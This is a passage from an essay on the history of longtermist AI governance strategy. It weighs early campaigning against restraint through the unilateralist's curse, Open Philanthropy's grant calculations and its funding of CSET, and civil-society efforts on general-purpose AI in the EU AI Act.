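The founding of OpenAI is a possible example. Elon Musk, one of the founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, which Bostrom quotes as a stated motive for the project. Musk was worried about powerful AI and responded by helping to set up another developer. But his remark does not show that public warnings led to OpenAI's founding, or that its founders would otherwise have stayed out of a promising industry.

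Silence can also attract notice, as Bostrom pointed out, because attempts to keep something secret sometimes draw more attention to it. He added that public knowledge of what AI can do lets people forecast the risks better and spend more on solutions. Products may also have been the most effective publicity. According to Transformer, senior officials in the Biden administration became increasingly concerned about artificial general intelligence after the release of ChatGPT. This casts some doubt on how much cautious people could have achieved by keeping quiet.

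### Politicisation

Campaigners' first allies may all come from one party. The other party then sees the cause as its opponents' and judges new evidence accordingly, so a law that could have had broad support passes only when one party controls the government. Campaigners can also discredit themselves. If someone had demanded emergency laws in 2018 against machines that did not exist, and nothing had happened for several years, officials might have doubted a later warning that was justified.

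This worry appears mostly in passing in sources from the period. Brundage, for example, remarked that large intergovernmental projects might make AI too political. Bostrom said that people who trust expert decision-making might cite the European debates over genetically modified crops as a case where broad public involvement impeded a beneficial technology. He also gave the opposing view, that the stakes are too high to leave decisions to programmers, chief executives and government insiders, who may serve narrow interests.

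The analogy with crops supports only part of the argument. It suggests that public controversy can slow a technology, which is not obviously bad for someone who fears that technology. Those urging caution also needed a case in which early safety campaigners had made later safety rules harder to pass, and the crop debates are not clearly an example of this.

Restraint might not have kept AI out of party politics either, because rules that cost companies money give them a reason to fight. Zuckerberg told senators in 2018, before longtermists were campaigning for much, that regulation would help China. Transformer reports that by August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. That fund came after safety advocates had begun to campaign, so we can't tell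 from its timing whether it was a backlash against them.

### Displacement

Muehlhauser gives the example of strict American and European rules, which might make AI development safer there but shift more of it to less careful states. Whether such rules help or harm can depend on a small difference in how much work moves.

In an invented example, a rule cuts the risk from each unit of domestic development by 30%, and development abroad is twice as risky as domestic development was before the rule. If 20% of the work moves abroad, total risk falls from 1 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.96. If 25% moves, total risk rises to 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.025. The rule becomes harmful when more than about 23% of the work moves, and nobody in 2017 could have predicted so precisely how much would move.

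In a more exotic example, Bostrom imagined a country passing laws to protect future computer programs that could suffer. Their owners could quickly move them abroad, because software crosses borders more easily than workers do and can provide most services from anywhere. This explains clearly why regulation might drive AI abroad faster than it does factories, but the industry in the example did not exist.

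Much of AI development is less mobile than this example suggests, because it needs large numbers of computers, which Bostrom noted governments can control to some degree. The American chip restrictions of 2022 were an attempt to do so. For development to move elsewhere, rivals must also be able to take it over. According to Transformer, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

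Companies have repeated the displacement argument against much milder rules. In 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, Andreessen Horowitz funded a website aimed at residents with the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The argument may still be sound, but predictions from interested parties are not evidence that developers actually move. Nobody had measured the effect, so displacement remained a reasonable conjecture.

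### The unilateralist's curse

The sixth mechanism can operate even when everyone involved wants what is best for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg considered a group of such people, each of whom can take some step without the others' permission. Each forms an honest but fallible estimate of whether the step would do good. If they all act on their own estimates, the step happens if even one of them judges it good, so the most optimistic person decides for the group.

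Take an action that is in fact harmful, and five actors who each have a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. Each of them has a 90% chance of correctly holding back. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance that at least one acts is therefore 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Each person is right nine times out of ten, yet the group does harm two times out of five. The risk rises with the number of people able to act:

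| Number of actors | Chance that at least one takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If each of N people has a chance p of error, the chance that at least one of them errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues derived p from the size of the mistake a person would have to make, so people are more likely to take a mildly harmful step than a disastrous one.

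They proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same step and rejected it, and to discount one's own enthusiasm accordingly. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people are able to act, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and if four are, it rises to 1. Another way is to vote. If the five actors in the example follow the majority, they do harm only if at least three of them err, and the chance of that is under 1%.

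Their historical examples include the grazier Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which others could have done but had not. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. They also cite a case of successful restraint, in which American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year.

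Bostrom and colleagues conceded, however, that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the war in Vietnam was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable, and that in the past too much deference may have offset the curse. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may still conform enough to cancel it out. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, emphasised the concession about history.

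Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, accepted the mathematics in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) but doubted that the curse matters in most of life, because societies already have institutions to catch individual errors. For example, a chemist who finds a promising but possibly toxic drug should pass it on, because it will go through years of trials before it reaches patients. He thought the curse was most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he said that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fit all three categories.

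Armstrong's distinction matters for policy work because the model best fits acts that one person can take alone, such as publishing an alarming paper or giving a reckless interview. No one can pass a law alone, and many people have a chance to stop a bill, so legislation is closer to the reverse case that Bostrom and colleagues also described, in which any member of a group can block a good plan. If five people can each veto a beneficial law and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, the chance that someone blocks it is again 41%. The curse is therefore a stronger reason to be careful about public statements than to decline to support legislation.

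The calculation also assumes that people's errors are independent. People at FHI and Open Philanthropy worked so closely that they would often have made the same mistakes, which makes the curse weaker within such a group. Five people who always make the same mistake have a 10% chance of doing harm, the same as one person.

Restraint achieves little when only some actors practise it. If twenty people each have an independent 10% chance of taking a harmful step, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If five of them hold back out of principle, it is still 79%. The cautious circle was a small part of AI policy, and most of the people who could start a campaign or frighten a government did not belong to it.

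## The funder's view: support only goals whose benefit is reasonably clear

A funder's restraint has wider effects than a researcher's because the funder also influences which campaigns other people can afford to run. Muehlhauser explained how Open Philanthropy decided what to support in its December 2020 post. He gave more detail in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* in July 2021, where he spoke only for himself.

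Open Philanthropy was unsure whether many policy goals would do more good than harm, so it backed the few whose benefit seemed reasonably clear and otherwise paid for research, training and advice.

### The calculation

Muehlhauser gave the arithmetic in a footnote. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. Now suppose the chance of achieving nothing is only 40%, and the remaining 20% is a chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000. Each unit of benefit now costs twice as much, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as to do harm.

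Whether to make the second grant depends on what else the money could buy. Open Philanthropy recommended only grants above a threshold of expected benefit per dollar. It used a separate threshold for longtermist grants and had not yet decided where to set it. Suppose, for illustration, that this threshold was 25 units per $1 million. If h is the chance of harm, and a higher h lowers only the chance of achieving nothing, the grant is worth 40 − 100h units and falls below the threshold once h exceeds 15%.

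| Chance of +100 | Chance of nothing | Chance of −100 | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 (Muehlhauser's first grant) |
| 40% | 45% | 15% | 25 | $40,000 (the invented bar) |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 (Muehlhauser's second grant) |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | no expected benefit at any price |

In his example, the harm replaces outcomes in which nothing would have happened. Doubts about a law can lower its expected value more, because the outcome its supporters count as a success may be the harmful one. Each percentage point of probability that moves from +100 to −100 lowers the expected value by two units, so the first grant would fall below the invented bar after a shift of 7.5 points.

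Muehlhauser stressed that this was normal cost-benefit analysis. Open Philanthropy practised hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for a few very large successes. A grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of +400 is worth 40 units, the same as the first grant in the table, and a hits-based funder would be equally happy to make either. The calculation also allows some grants that might do harm. If success in the second grant were worth 200 units, the grant would be worth 80 − 20 = 60 and would easily clear the bar.

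The second grant also has a positive value. A funder with better options should turn it down, but a campaigner whose next best project is worth less than 20 units should go ahead. The calculation is therefore a much stronger reason for Open Philanthropy not to fund a doubtful campaign than for other people not to run one.

Muehlhauser reported that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants in AI governance to spend as fast as it wanted. He said it would rather save the money or spend it in another area than lower its standard. Saving makes sense if later opportunities will be at least as good, but that is doubtful if the important decisions come early.

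His figures were hypothetical, and he published no such estimate for a real policy. Readers could follow his reasoning, but they could not check whether Open Philanthropy was right to pass over a particular goal.

### Very large harms

For more on sign uncertainty, Muehlhauser referred readers to *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020), by the philosophers Kokotajlo and Oprea. They began with the belief, held by many effective altruists, that the best charities do orders of magnitude more good than the average one (in statistical terms, the distribution of benefits has a heavy tail). They argued that the usual reasons for believing this are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of harms, in which the worst projects do orders of magnitude more damage than moderately harmful ones.

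One of their arguments concerns crowding out. If someone takes on an important goal that a more competent person would otherwise have pursued, and then fails, the world loses what the more competent person would have achieved. That loss can be as large as the success the first person hoped for. They concluded that a class of projects could do harm on balance even if almost every project in it did good.

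Muehlhauser's calculation changes a great deal if the possible harm is 10,000 units instead of 100. The grant is then worth 40 − 10,000h, where h is the chance of harm, and it falls below the invented bar once h exceeds 0.15%. Nobody can estimate to within a tenth of a percentage point how likely an AI law is to backfire.

However, a 0.15% chance of gaining 10,000 units offsets an equal chance of losing them. A funder who considered only the disastrous outcomes would reject almost everything, including research, since a paper can alarm the wrong reader and a new institute can crowd out a better one. Kokotajlo and Oprea did not recommend inaction. They thought heavy tails on both sides made research into effectiveness more valuable, and stopping someone else's disastrous project could be among the best things an altruist can do. In AI policy, that could mean campaigning against a bad law.

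### What the grants paid for

The 2020 post lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. Muehlhauser guessed that 22 of them went almost wholly to AI governance. He described four kinds of work that the funder favoured.

The funder paid for research on how AI might develop, which capabilities could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, and which intermediate goals would help. GovAI was the main example. It also paid for field-building, such as scholarships and 80,000 Hours' career advice.

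Some grants went to training and advice for governments and companies. Open Philanthropy gave the Wilson Center, a nonpartisan policy forum in Washington, $400,000 over two years for seminars on AI policy. According to Good Ventures, the foundation that publishes many of these grants, Open Philanthropy hoped the seminars would "help raise the salience of AI policy" there and give influence to one or more thinkers in the city. It later added $496,540 for more seminars. By January 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*, the support had grown to a two-year, $2 million programme for congressional staff and other policymakers. People in the same circle feared that attention to AI could set off a race or premature regulation, so Open Philanthropy was betting that the right kind of attention would do more good than harm.

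Open Philanthropy also funded advocacy when it thought the goal was sound. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of such goals, because his expectations about their long-run effects were still changing. His main example was assurance, meaning evidence that an AI system will behave as intended, including in conditions its developers did not test. He wanted more work on methods of assurance, and he wanted more people to know how hard assurance is to obtain for advanced systems. Open Philanthropy gave the research organisation RAND a planning grant of $30,751 for Andrew Lohn to explore the state of these methods. It then sponsored the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to study machine learning in systems where failure can kill people. The study committee's terms allowed it to report findings but not to make recommendations.

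The consulting firm WestExec had more freedom. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* describes a $540,000 contract to produce and distribute a report on how the Department of Defense should improve its testing of deep learning systems, covering policy, process and funding. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, wrote the report with Gabrielle Chefitz and Avril Haines. According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, the Georgetown think tank, another Open Philanthropy grantee, hosted a webinar on the report, and Richard Danzig, whose own work Open Philanthropy had funded through CNAS, led the discussion.

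Better testing has an uncertain benefit, even though it sounds like a goal that anyone worried about AI could support. CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing* argued that a robust testing system would increase trust in military AI and so accelerate its deployment. Testing may stop the armed forces from fielding an unreliable system, but it may also persuade them to rely on AI sooner and in more places, and longtermists disagreed about whether faster progress was safer. The goal could still be good on balance, since a military that intends to use AI anyway should test it. The case suggests that a funder has to read "clearly good" quite loosely to support any policy goal at all.

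Muehlhauser seems to have known this. In another list, Open Philanthropy named work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, from studies of semiconductor supply chains to newsletters on AI policy. He added in a footnote that each item had presumably helped by only a very small amount, "typically with some remaining sign uncertainty". In practice, the funder looked for projects whose expected benefit justified the cost, and did not require proof that they could do no harm.

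### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Open Philanthropy made its boldest grant recommendation in January 2019: $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies how new technologies affect national and international security. Georgetown University announced the centre in *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

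Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected more people to demand government action if AI kept advancing quickly. The effects of that action would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have good advisers before the demands came. It also worried that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. A country ahead of its rivals can still suffer an accident or drift into an arms race that none of them wanted. Danzig had made this argument in the report *Technology Roulette*, and Open Philanthropy hoped that well-informed officials would take it seriously.

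Much of the case for the grant rested on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. His founding team included William Hannas, who had been a leading analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate. The team planned to track technology in countries that mattered to American policy, write reports with practical policy options, and train people for important government roles.

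Open Philanthropy wrote that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might prompt such involvement by drawing attention to AI and security. It funded CSET anyway because it believed that CSET shared its caution and would communicate carefully. It also said that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

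CSET grew fast. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant notice records $2 million in November 2019 for work on AI and cybersecurity. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.9 million over three years, bringing Open Philanthropy's three grants to $101.9 million. By the time CSET announced that its funding would pass $100 million, Dewey Murdick had replaced Matheny as director, and the center had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Former employees were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress, and reports by the White House and the National Security Commission on AI had cited CSET's research.

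These figures, from CSET's own announcement, are good evidence that CSET had become influential. It is much harder to tell whether that influence reduced extreme risks. For example, CSET's semiconductor research is relevant to the 2022 American chip export controls, but judging its contribution requires first deciding whether the controls made the world safer.

### Three bottlenecks

Open Philanthropy could launch a large think tank and still struggle to spend its budget well. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser attributed this difficulty to three bottlenecks.

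Very few people were longtermists, and fewer still had the skills and interest to work on AI governance. So the vast majority of the grants had supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share the funder's philosophy and might never have heard of it.

Open Philanthropy also lacked strategic clarity, meaning that it did not understand how AI might develop, and what would affect the outcome, well enough to say which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. With more clarity, the shortage of longtermists would have mattered less, because a funder that knows a certain kind of inspection regime is good can pay any competent arms control expert to work on it, whatever the expert thinks about the distant future.

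Funding research was the obvious way to get the missing clarity, but it was hard to define projects that would help longtermists choose their goals and that other people could carry out. Some projects involved information that was dangerous to spread. More often, researchers would approach a question differently if they weren't thinking about the very long run. An economist asked how AI regulation affects innovation might reasonably measure patents and prices over five years and never study the long-run effects that Open Philanthropy needed to understand.

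The bottlenecks reinforced one another. Outsiders could not easily be useful until the goals were clearer, and clarifying the goals required research that only the few insiders could do. Muehlhauser thought the field was making progress and might see a breakthrough within a few years. He also said that Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before it acted, although he took their lack of consensus as a sign that the questions were hard.

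### Preparing for an "AI crunch time"

Much like Flynn, Muehlhauser advised individuals to prepare now and act once the picture was clearer. That clarity might come from research or from watching how things turned out. He suggested that longtermists test different kinds of work and build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of service.

Muehlhauser thought it might be especially valuable to prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. If one came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to be made by technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and by companies with very large computing resources, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.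 A few semiconductor firms might matter too. He offered these as personal guesses and did not argue for them. He also warned that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch time, though they could be hard to recognise that early.

Long preparation is a good plan for most of Muehlhauser's range but a poor one for its early end. Someone who started in 2021 and needed ten years to reach a position of influence would get there in 2031. If the crunch time began in 2025 and lasted two years, it would be over by then. If it lasted 15 years, nine would remain. If it began in 2060, the person would probably be near retirement, and would have done more by teaching successors.

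He opened the 2020 post with a case in which preparation had proved useful. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and some could easily have reached terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on the problem, and one of its members, Ash Carter, presented a report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later recalled that they built a consensus among senators in three to four weeks. The law that followed paid to secure and dismantle the weapons, and by 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads.

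The story supports having experts ready when a government suddenly wants advice. Muehlhauser used it only to show how beneficial technology governance can be, and denied that it made AI arms control an urgent priority. Sign uncertainty was also much less of a problem in 1991, because hardly anyone in Washington doubted that securing loose warheads would be beneficial. Carter could concentrate on how to secure them and on persuading senators to pay. An AI expert in a similar meeting in 2021 might not have known which law to ask for, even with the senators' full attention.

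### Whether field-building avoids the problem

Field-building lets a funder put off choosing a policy, but the people it trains and the institutions it builds will eventually recommend policies, and those recommendations may be mistaken.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder postpones the choice by spending $1 million on a training programme, which produces an official who will one day decide whether a policy passes. The policy is equally likely to be worth +100 units or −100, so if the official approves it regardless, the expected value is zero. If the official judges it correctly with probability q, and approves it only when it looks good, the expected value is 0.5 × 100q − 0.5 × 100(1 − q) = 100q − 50. An official who is right half the time adds nothing, and one who is right 60% of the time adds 10 units. To reach the invented bar of 25 units, the official must be right at least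 75% of the time.

So field-building replaces uncertainty about a policy with uncertainty about a future official's judgement. This is often worthwhile, because the official will know more than the funder does now and can reject a bad policy, whereas people already campaigning for that policy cannot easily reverse their position. But it works only if the right choice becomes clearer before the decision is due, and if the official still cares about the risks that worried the funder. Years in a defence ministry could teach someone a great deal about what is feasible, but could also lead them to see AI mainly as a contest with China.

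Some of the influence was more immediate. Open Philanthropy ran a technology policy fellowship that placed people in federal agencies and congressional offices. Muehlhauser recommended it even to people who did not yet know much about how policy is made. Fellows in agencies would write and edit policy documents and brief their superiors, so some would affect policy within months. CSET also planned from the start to offer officials practical options, and Open Philanthropy listed premature regulation among the risks of creating CSET.

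A funder also loses control of an institution as it succeeds. Open Philanthropy could have stopped funding CSET when Matheny left, but by then CSET had other funders, and former staff had taken government jobs that did not depend on any grant. Toner became interim head of CSET in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*) and testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 (CSET, *Helen Toner*). A funder in 2019 could choose people it trusted, but it could not know what they would be asked seven years later or how they would answer.

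Still, the field seems to have had fewer doubts about whether this work would do more good than harm than it had about regulation. A reader of Muehlhauser's second post suggested that few longtermists would dispute the goal of equipping the people in charge of AI policy to make good decisions. Muehlhauser replied that even goals like this lacked consensus, but that some critics worried less about harm than about whether better-informed governments would make a decisive difference. Under his own rule, a funder can accept that doubt more easily than a doubt about harm, because if better-informed governments make no difference, the only loss is the grant.

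## The view that it was better to act early and correct mistakes

Some of the first readers of Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* thought he was asking people to wait for clarity that might never come. In their 2017 comments, they agreed with much of what he wrote, including the advice to seek influential jobs in government, but doubted that the field should hold back its proposals in the meantime.

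### The replies to Flynn

The fullest reply came from a commenter, klevanoff, who claimed inside knowledge of policymaking. Klevanoff argued that delay also has lasting effects, because others would make policy and gain influence in the meantime.

klevanoff also did not expect research to settle the matter. AI strategy is full of "wicked problems", which nobody can define cleanly or solve once and for all, so confidence in most recommendations would stay low however long people studied them. Once further study takes a lot of effort and yields little, it makes sense to recommend the best policy available. Delay also causes direct harm. For example, people died of preventable disease before governments adopted sanitary standards.

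Flynn put policy recommendations near the end of his sequence, after the research. In klevanoff's view, making a recommendation could itself be a way of doing research. Once a proposal is public, supporters refine it and critics look for faults, and this can go on for years before any legislature votes. Another of klevanoff's arguments was directed at people who feared that warnings would start a race. Someone was going to tell officials about AI in any case, and the first people to do so would influence how officials thought about it later, so it was better for officials to hear about safety first than about military advantage.

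The last argument was that people can learn from small mistakes with little harm if they make them early. If some mistakes are hard to foresee, a field that waits will make them later, when the consequences are worse. Still, the commenter, klevanoff, did not call for immediate action but wanted the field to decide how much uncertainty it would accept and when to become more active.

WillPearson, replying to klevanoff, suggested that longtermists start by working on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and make clear that this was only the first stage. WillPearson reasoned that politicians were preparing for job losses from narrow AI and gave little thought to general AI, which most people expected to be more than twenty years away. The work would earn longtermists a reputation they could draw on later, and it could do good directly, since mass unemployment might destabilise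 countries.

Another reader of Flynn's essay suspected that in some policy areas the time for effective action might be as short as one to five years, and asked whether disentanglement would ever make policy goals clear enough. To this reader, trying to foresee everything that could go wrong with a policy seemed a bit like trying to do the same for an AI design. The reader thought people were more likely to get a chance to correct a policy than an AI design, though correcting a policy might also be very hard, and suggested that the field "start iterating and create feedback loops".

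A further objection came from a reader with experience of the medical establishment. The reader predicted that if ten clever effective altruists drew up a neat set of hypotheses about it, an experienced insider could refute them in minutes. Governments and large companies are complex too, the reader argued, so people learn more about them by working in them, even on less important issues, than by theorising. This is a good objection to relying on a few gifted theorists, but a weaker one to waiting, because people who need years inside a ministry to understand it are not ready to campaign when they arrive.

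### Mistakes that last, and feedback that comes late

Flynn had already given part of the cautious side's answer, that some steps are hard to take back. The commenter klevanoff strengthened this answer by conceding that nobody may know beforehand which actions are reversible. Experimenting is safe only if people can tell which actions they can reverse, and in 2017 they often could not. Even klevanoff, the leading critic of waiting, wanted more research, on path dependence in policymaking.

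The cautious side could also answer that correcting mistakes requires feedback, and feedback about rare disasters comes late. Suppose that AI carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, which a good law would halve and a bad law would double. Someone is two-thirds sure that a new law is good, then sees ten years pass without a catastrophe. That outcome is about 95% likely under the good law and 82% likely under the bad one, so it should raise the person's confidence only from 67% to 70%.

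Regulators can get other kinds of feedback sooner, learning within a few years whether companies comply, whether developers move abroad, and whether tests find faults before release. A modest law, for example, might have produced the first data on developers moving abroad. Regulators can learn much less from a trial about whether slower or faster AI progress is safer, the question that most divided the field. The case for early action was therefore strongest where people were unsure how companies and officials would respond.

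### A model of acting now against waiting

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which facts would decide the dispute. If a policy has a two-thirds chance of being worth +100 and a one-third chance of being worth −100, acting now has an expected value of 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 100, or about 33.3.

Now suppose that waiting will certainly reveal whether the policy is good. The campaigner adopts it if it is good and drops it if it is bad, for an expected value of 2/3 × 100 = 66.7. Delay reduces that value because the policy has less time to work or powerful companies have become entrenched. Waiting is still better than acting now unless delay removes more than half of the value.

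Research may also fail to give an answer. Suppose it gives one only 30% of the time, and the campaigner otherwise acts on the original odds. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 66.7 + 0.7 × 33.3 = 43.3 before any loss from delay. Acting now is worth 33.3, or about 77% of that, so waiting is better only if delay destroys less than about 23% of the value.

Both results depend on how much harm a bad policy does before someone corrects it. The table varies that harm and keeps everything else the same.

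| Harm if the policy is bad | Value of acting now | Largest loss from delay at which waiting still wins, if research always gives the answer | The same, if research gives the answer 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −150 (the mistake grows) | 16.7 | 75% | 47% |
| −100 | 33.3 | 50% | 23% |
| −50 | 50 | 25% | 9% |
| −20 (quick repeal) | 60 | 10% | 3% |

Flynn expected research to give answers and feared that mistakes would last, so his argument fits the upper rows and the third column. The critics' argument fits the lower rows and the last column. In the bottom right corner, a delay that reduced the policy's value by 5% would already be too long.

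The odds of two in three also favour action. If the policy is as likely to do 100 units of harm as 100 units of good, acting now has an expected value of zero, and waiting is better if it might teach us something. Early action therefore makes sense only when a policy already looks more likely to help than to harm, or when its mistakes would do little harm. Muehlhauser reported that experienced people in the field could agree on very few policies that would do more good than harm.

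The model counts other people's actions as a loss from delay. If there is a 40% chance that governments will settle the question during the wait and can't be persuaded to change course afterwards, waiting loses 40% of its value. With a possible harm of −100, that loss is acceptable if waiting is certain to produce an answer, but far too large if the chance of an answer is only 30%.

### Governments did not wait

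As predicted, others soon made policy. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) dates the Chinese State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan to 20 July 2017, two months before Flynn posted his essay. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, China meant to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth a trillion yuan. The plan also covered regulation, ethical norms and security. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists governance principles from June 2019, guidance on ethical risks from January 2021 and a code of ethics from September 2021, all non-mandatory. Another firm, HSF Kramer, describes Chinese regulations for specific applications, including algorithms and generative services.

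China's plan is good evidence that governments would act, but it does little to show that longtermists lost much by holding back, because a few researchers in Oxford probably could not have changed a text drafted for the State Council. To show that longtermists lost much, critics of restraint need examples of policies that outsiders could have helped shape.

One such case was the AI principles adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD (2019) announced on 22 May that its 36 members and six other countries had agreed to the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI, under which systems should be robust, safe, fair and trustworthy. Alexander (2019) announced American support in *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, business, universities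 and civil society had advised on the text. In *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), the privacy organisation EPIC credits civil society groups with a key role, though EPIC had itself taken part in the process.

The principles are not binding, but they may still matter because OECD guidelines on privacy underlie many national privacy laws, as CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* points out. The G20 adopted principles drawn from the OECD's within three weeks, which is the sort of early influence klevanoff had in mind. But the wording was so broad that most of the questions on Flynn's list remained open, so a longtermist who stayed away in 2019 could still argue about them later.

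### The EU AI Act

The European Union went further and wrote a binding law. The European Commission, its executive arm, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by what people used them for, banned a few uses and put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones. Two groups concerned with extreme risks had begun working on it by August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

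Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), a team mostly from two Cambridge research centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, generally supported the draft regulation in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, but wanted it to be easier to change. The draft let the Commission add new high-risk uses only within eight listed areas. The team wanted the Commission to be able to add uses outside those areas and to consider harm to society as well as to individuals. For instance, a digital assistant that steers millions of people towards one ideology might harm society without doing measurable harm to any one user.

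They also wanted fixed dates for revising the law, a European database of AI safety incidents, and a public register that officials could expand, perhaps to include the computing power behind each system. They knew that officials might not use a power to revise, and cited arms control regimes that had struggled to keep their lists of controlled items up to date. The submission combined the two positions of 2017, since the team proposed policy while uncertain and much of what they proposed was ways to correct mistakes.

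Clarke and colleagues also noticed that the draft left unclear who had to meet the requirements if one company adapted another's general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, to make decisions in a legal or healthcare setting. They urged the Commission to deal with this "before these systems become more dominant in the market".

The Future of Life Institute campaigned mainly on the same gap, which arose because the draft tied a developer's duties to a system's intended purpose. An image system may be intended to detect skin cancer or potholes, but a general-purpose system can do both jobs and many others, including some its developer never planned. The institute had published an open letter from leading European AI researchers before the draft appeared, according to its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* followed on 4 August 2021.

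The first official response took the opposite approach. Member states negotiate EU laws in the Council, whose presidency rotates every six months. On 29 November 2021 the Slovenian presidency circulated a text under which selling a general-purpose system would not, by itself, trigger any obligation. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the reasoning that such a system should not count as having an intended purpose.

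The Future of Life Institute responded with detailed proposals. Its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) put general-purpose systems first in a list that also covered manipulation and whistleblowers. Two months later, its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) offered finished articles for the law. These would require developers to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems. Developers would also need an assessment involving an outside body before putting a system on the market.

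In May 2022 France, which then held the presidency, proposed bringing general-purpose systems under the law. Jones (2022) announced in the *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* that France had backed one of the institute's major positions. The French text required developers to demonstrate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain a risk management system.

The Council later weakened this. *Council of EU* (2022), the press release announcing the member states' common position on 6 December, states that certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that became part of high-risk ones, but not directly. The Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact and write a further legal act setting out how to apply them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) says the Council postponed the hard questions.

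### How much the campaign achieved

The Future of Life Institute claims an "instrumental role" in getting general-purpose systems into the EU's AI Act. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) presents the French proposal as the turning point and says that the proposal's provisions went into the version Parliament passed in June 2023. The report leaves out the Council's retreat in December 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, concluded in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (February 2023) that industry pressure had led both the Council and Parliament to postpone the issue.

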